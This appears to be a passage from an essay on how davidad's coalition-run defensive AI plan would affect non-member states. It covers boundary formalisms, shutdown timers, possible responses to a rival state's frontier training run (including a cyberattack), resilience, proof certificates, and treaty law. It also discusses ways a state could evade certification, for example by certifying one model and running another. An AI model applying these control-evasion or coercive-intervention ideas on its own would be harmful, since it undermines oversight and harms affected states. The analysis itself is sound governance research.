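Even a coalition with fair voting rules would leave many countries outside, some because they weren't invited and others because they refused to join. Members could count people in those countries as stakeholders, but davidad's plan doesn't require this. He wrote no rules for non-members, so readers have to infer how the plan would affect those countries from what he wants the system to do.

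### What davidad promises and what he leaves out

In the comments under his 2022 post, davidad calls for an "anti-AGI defensive TAI", a transformative AI that would protect people from other powerful AI. It would run for a limited time, keep formally defined harms near zero, and leave everyone with enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. He doesn't restrict these protections to coalition members. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he says that such a system might also perform a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, and that it would give humanity more time.

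Davidad sets out no duties for outsiders. They don't have to pay, report their training runs or admit inspectors. But the plan works only if no outsider can complete an unverified system of comparable power and cause a catastrophe with it. So outsiders must choose not to build one, somebody must stop them, or the coalition must make their system harmless. Outsiders would also have to live with infrastructure they never approved, because he expects the coalition's system to spend its first period building on a planetary scale. He doesn't describe this infrastructure, but it is hard to imagine anything of that size leaving outsiders unaffected.

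The promise about living standards doesn't cover income that people would have gained without the coalition. Suppose average income in a poor non-member is $3,000 a year, and its government expects an AI industry of its own to triple that. If the coalition's system blocks the industry and income stays at $3,000, the promise is kept, even though people miss out on the expected $6,000 increase. The coalition could instead set the floor at what the country would otherwise have earned. It would then have to predict that figure, and members who expected the AI race to end in extinction would put it close to zero.

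### Boundaries

Much of the protection for outsiders would come from boundaries. Critch, who developed the idea, defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. His examples, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a firewall and a national border. He does not count every rule or social norm as a boundary. Davidad wants the system to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considers far less ambitious than teaching it human values.

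The mathematics uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposes measuring an intrusion by the information that gets through. Over one step of time, the leak is roughly

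leak = I(inside tomorrow; outside today | inside and boundary today)

I is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about the first quantity from the second once you know everything after the bar. Suppose a gunman in another room tosses a fair coin and shoots a healthy man if it lands heads. Nothing in the man's body or on his skin today shows whether he will be alive tomorrow, but the coin does, so the leak is one bit. If the gunman sends him a letter instead, the words reach his mind through his eyes, which are part of the boundary, so the leak is zero.

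This is a serious gap for outsiders, because a very persuasive chatbot could change a whole population's politics without any leak. Such a chatbot is also one of Kolly and Segerie's two examples of a pivotal process. Davidad does want to cover more than physical harm. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue, he hopes to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. To avoid excluding them, the system might use boundaries to identify the humans in its world-model and treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. He says he hasn't thought much about this.

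In the dialogue, Davidad also agrees that the boundaries he has in mind are mainly those of humans, to some degree those of plants and animals, and "maybe nations, institutions, and other things". The "maybe" leaves unclear whether the plan would protect the boundaries of a state outside the coalition. One reader points out that the borders of communities have no single natural definition because culture and law determine them, and suggests that designers use the boundaries the law already protects. That would give every recognised state its existing border but would not settle territorial disputes.

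Protecting boundaries is also difficult because people can consent to having them crossed. A system that simply protected skin would stop a surgeon from operating on a willing patient. Critch's answer is what davidad calls "boundary protocols", which would let people open their own boundaries, but davidad doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. A non-member that wanted the coalition's help on its territory might be unable to accept it without such protocols. Using them would also require somebody to decide whether a dictator can consent for the people he rules.

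### The time limit and the first period

Kolly and Segerie describe training agents with a reward that turns negative if they haven't stopped by a set time, which makes a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. Members who disliked the policy could refuse to renew it when its time ran out, and the operators, who would also be members, could delete it early, but outsiders could only wait. If the policy ran for several decades, a generation in non-member countries could grow up under it without any chance to object.

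The infrastructure would remain after the policy stopped. One commenter on the boundaries compilation imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. People die even though the AI never crosses anyone's boundary. A non-member that relied on the coalition for clean water would face a smaller version of this danger whenever the policy expired. The coalition could reduce the danger by training local engineers and handing over the water plant well before then.

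Under Davidad's rule, only the system's own effects count while it builds its infrastructure. Suppose 500 people a year die in a war between two non-members, and the building work would cause two more deaths. During this period, only the two deaths count against the system, so it can leave the war alone. Afterwards, presumably all 502 count, so it would have to do something about the war. Outsiders would therefore keep more freedom at first and get more protection later, though the system would interfere more in their affairs to provide it.

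The same rule applies to dangerous AI. If a non-member's AI caused a catastrophe during the first period, that would not count against the coalition's system, so the limits on harm alone would not require the system to intervene. Any requirement to intervene would have to come from the pivotal process, which the members choose.

### A non-member that trains its own model

Suppose F, a state outside the coalition, begins training a frontier model in a data centre near its capital. F has broken no promise, and its engineers think the model is safe. The coalition's system could respond in several ways.

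| Response | Does it cross a boundary? | What it might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Offer F a verified system or a share of the benefits | Not if F agrees | Ends the danger if F gives up its own model |
| Watch the data centre from space | Nothing enters F, but information leaves | Gives early warning |
| Persuade F's engineers to stop | Not by the measure of leaks, though it may violate their autonomy | Could end the project |
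| Advise members to stop selling F chips | No | Slows F down unless it has another supplier |
| Strengthen defences outside F | No | Limits the damage F's model could do |
| Disable the data centre by cyberattack | Yes: a firewall and, if nations count, a border | Stops this training run |

A system that respected every boundary on Critch's list could take every action in the table except the last, so a determined F could finish its model. If only human bodies counted as boundaries, the system could attack the data centre as long as nobody got hurt.

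The coalition could also write an exception for emergencies. One suggestion in the comments on the compilation is to minimise net boundary violations, so that the system may cross one boundary to prevent worse violations elsewhere. The commenter disliked how close this comes to utilitarianism. F would have a more practical complaint, which is that the rule would permit the system to do almost anything to it. A 0.1% chance that F's model kills all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and almost any action against F would be a smaller violation.

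Dalrymple's example of a specification has a similar weakness, because its limit on harm covers only people who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. Suppose the cyberattack might also cut the power to a hospital and harm a patient, with probability q. Let c be the probability that F's model would otherwise kill everyone, and suppose the two risks are independent. In the worlds where everyone would have died anyway, harm to the patient doesn't count, so the limit becomes

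(1 − c) × q < 0.0001

If F's model is certainly safe (c = 0), the system may accept only a 0.01% risk to the patient. That limit rises to 0.02% if c is 50%, and to 1% if c is 99%. F's citizens therefore lose protection as the world-model's estimate of the danger from F's project rises. Members who wanted to stop F would have a motive to push the estimate up, so F would need to be able to inspect and challenge the world-model.

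The system might also do nothing. In a comment on LessWrong, davidad says this kind of paralysis is the most likely way for his approach to fail. If every useful response carries more risk than the specification allows, the checker approves none of them and F finishes its model. F would have no grounds for complaint, but the members would have paid for a system that didn't end the acute risk period.

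### Stopping dangerous AI or surviving it

The coalition could end the acute risk period by preventing anyone from building an AI capable of irrecoverable catastrophe, or by making the world robust enough that no AI could cause one. Dalrymple's 2022 plan is usually read as taking the first approach, although a defensive AI could do either. In version 1.1 of the thesis, he takes the second. He wants safe AI to build "large-scale civilisational resilience" until humanity's vulnerability to rogue AI falls to an acceptable level.

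F would have to do much less under this approach. It could finish its model as long as it didn't attack anyone, which international law already forbids. Other countries would meanwhile repair their software, protect their power grids and watch for new diseases. They might want F to do the same, because a virus or a network of hijacked computers can spread from any country with weak defences. But F would have its own reasons to agree, and nobody would need to enter its data centre.

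However, resilience depends on defence keeping up with attack. Suppose a rogue AI attacks 1,000 important systems, each with a 99.9% chance of holding out. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That is tolerable if the worst result is a city without electricity for a week, but not if one of the systems is a laboratory that could release a virus able to kill most people. Resilience therefore works only if people can recover from any single failure and the defences are ready before the dangerous AI is.

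The best evidence for defence comes from software. In version 2.0 of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Professional hackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter could not take over its flight controls, because formally verified software kept the parts separate. Nobody can yet prove anything similar about the human immune system. Dalrymple has also worried about AI that gains control through ordinary trade or persuasion, which secure software would not prevent.

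ARIA turned to resilience largely because international agreement had become less likely. That is a good reason to do the work, but it isn't evidence that resilience would be enough without an agreement.

### Certificates that outsiders could use

Countries could use Dalrymple's shared platform for checking proofs about one another's AI systems without joining the coalition. A country would train its model and publish a certificate, a proof that the model obeys internationally agreed norms. Other countries would check the certificate with a simple program they had verified themselves, so they wouldn't have to trust the country that published it.

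F could even keep its model secret and show that it meets the norms with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. Dalrymple notes that such proofs still need a lot of computation, though the amount is falling. He also wanted the basic tools to be open source and free of patent claims, partly so that many actors could use them in this way. A non-member could therefore use them without a coalition's permission.

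Ammann points out that under version 2.0 of Dalrymple's thesis, outsiders still need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system actually in use. F could certify a harmless model and run a different one. Inspectors or tamper-resistant chips could tie the certificate to the hardware, but F would then have to let something foreign into its data centre after all. Outsiders also learn nothing from a certificate about a second data centre that F hasn't declared.

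F might also object to the norms themselves. If the coalition wrote them, F would be following rules it had no part in making and would also have to accept the coalition's world-model. Open talks on the norms would help, since a state might discuss testing standards with countries it would never trust to run a shared superintelligence.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch objects to a plan that resembles the OAA in one respect. Some people think the best or only way to reduce the risk is for one team to build a safe AGI and use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Critch thinks the arguments for this are flawed and that the intention itself harms any institution that adopts it. F's case suggests one reason, since F has a motive to hurry, hide the project or attack first if it expects the coalition's system to close its data centre as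 soon as the system is ready.

As an alternative, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests that humanity could change course through many acts by many people and institutions. Coordinating them takes more effort, but Critch thinks this approach may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. Supporters of the OAA can say the plan fits this description, because many governments would write the specification, check the proofs and vote on deployment. F could watch this for years, argue against it, or join.

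The difference between a coalition and a single company matters more during the preparation than at the end. If the system disables F's data centre, the effect on F is much the same whether one company or thirty governments approved it. An implementation-adequate coalition might also be quite small, and could go ahead even if most of the world's governments objected.

Some people also doubt that a gentle process could work. According to a commenter on Critch's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI, thinks that any act large enough to end the danger lies outside the range of policies that mainstream politicians will discuss. He thinks this includes Critch's own example, an "AI immune system" that would respond to dangerous AI. If he is right, a coalition of governments would struggle to authorise openly what its system had to do. Defenders of pivotal acts add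 that a general distrust of heroic solutions would be misleading if this were an exceptional case that needed one.

### What a treaty could require of F

International law gives a broad coalition no more authority over F than a narrow one. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires consent to an obligation to be express and in writing. If 190 countries agreed that nobody may train a model without a proof of safety, F could still legally train one without a proof. This supports Critch's position, because a coalition of any size would need some other justification for stopping F by force.

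The UN Security Council could impose obligations on states that do not join the coalition. Every UN member has already agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and in 2004 Resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, whether or not they had signed the treaties on those weapons. The Council could pass a similar resolution on AI, but any of its five permanent members could veto it. The coalition would therefore need the United States, China and Russia to at least abstain.

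A treaty can give a third state rights more easily than duties, because Article 36 presumes that the state accepts a right unless it indicates otherwise. Members could therefore turn davidad's promises, such as the floor on living standards, a ban on entering outsiders' territory without consent, or access to the world-model, into legal rights for outsiders. F would not have to sign anything. The members could make the promises more credible by also declaring that they may not withdraw these rights without F's agreement, but no court could force a superpower to keep them.

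The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has not stopped countries outside it from acquiring and keeping nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired them, although Israel has never confirmed it. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Suppliers restricted nuclear trade with India after its first test in 1974, but they made an exception for it in 2008, and India eventually recovered much of the trade.

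The world has survived these failures because a country can own a bomb for decades without using it. An unverified AI might cause a catastrophe even if its owner never meant to use it as a weapon. If the coalition relied on stopping every dangerous project, one holdout like India would be enough to defeat it. If it relied on resilience, F would remain a danger, but other countries might be able to live with it.

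The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is more encouraging for the coalition. From 1990 its members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members, and later they banned exports to them. A country that stayed out therefore lost much of its market and supply. Members also gave poorer countries money and extra time, and companies had found substitutes. By 2009 every UN member had joined. This supports the reply to Critch, since a large group of countries can use trade to put pressure on outsiders in a way that one laboratory could not.

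The protocol also allowed trade with a non-member if the parties decided that it was following the rules and it supplied data to show this. A coalition could likewise sell chips to F as long as F's certificates passed, without requiring F to join or accept the top-level policy. But F would have to give up far more than a country that changed the gas in its refrigerators, and a state that could make its own chips might decide the deal wasn't worth it.
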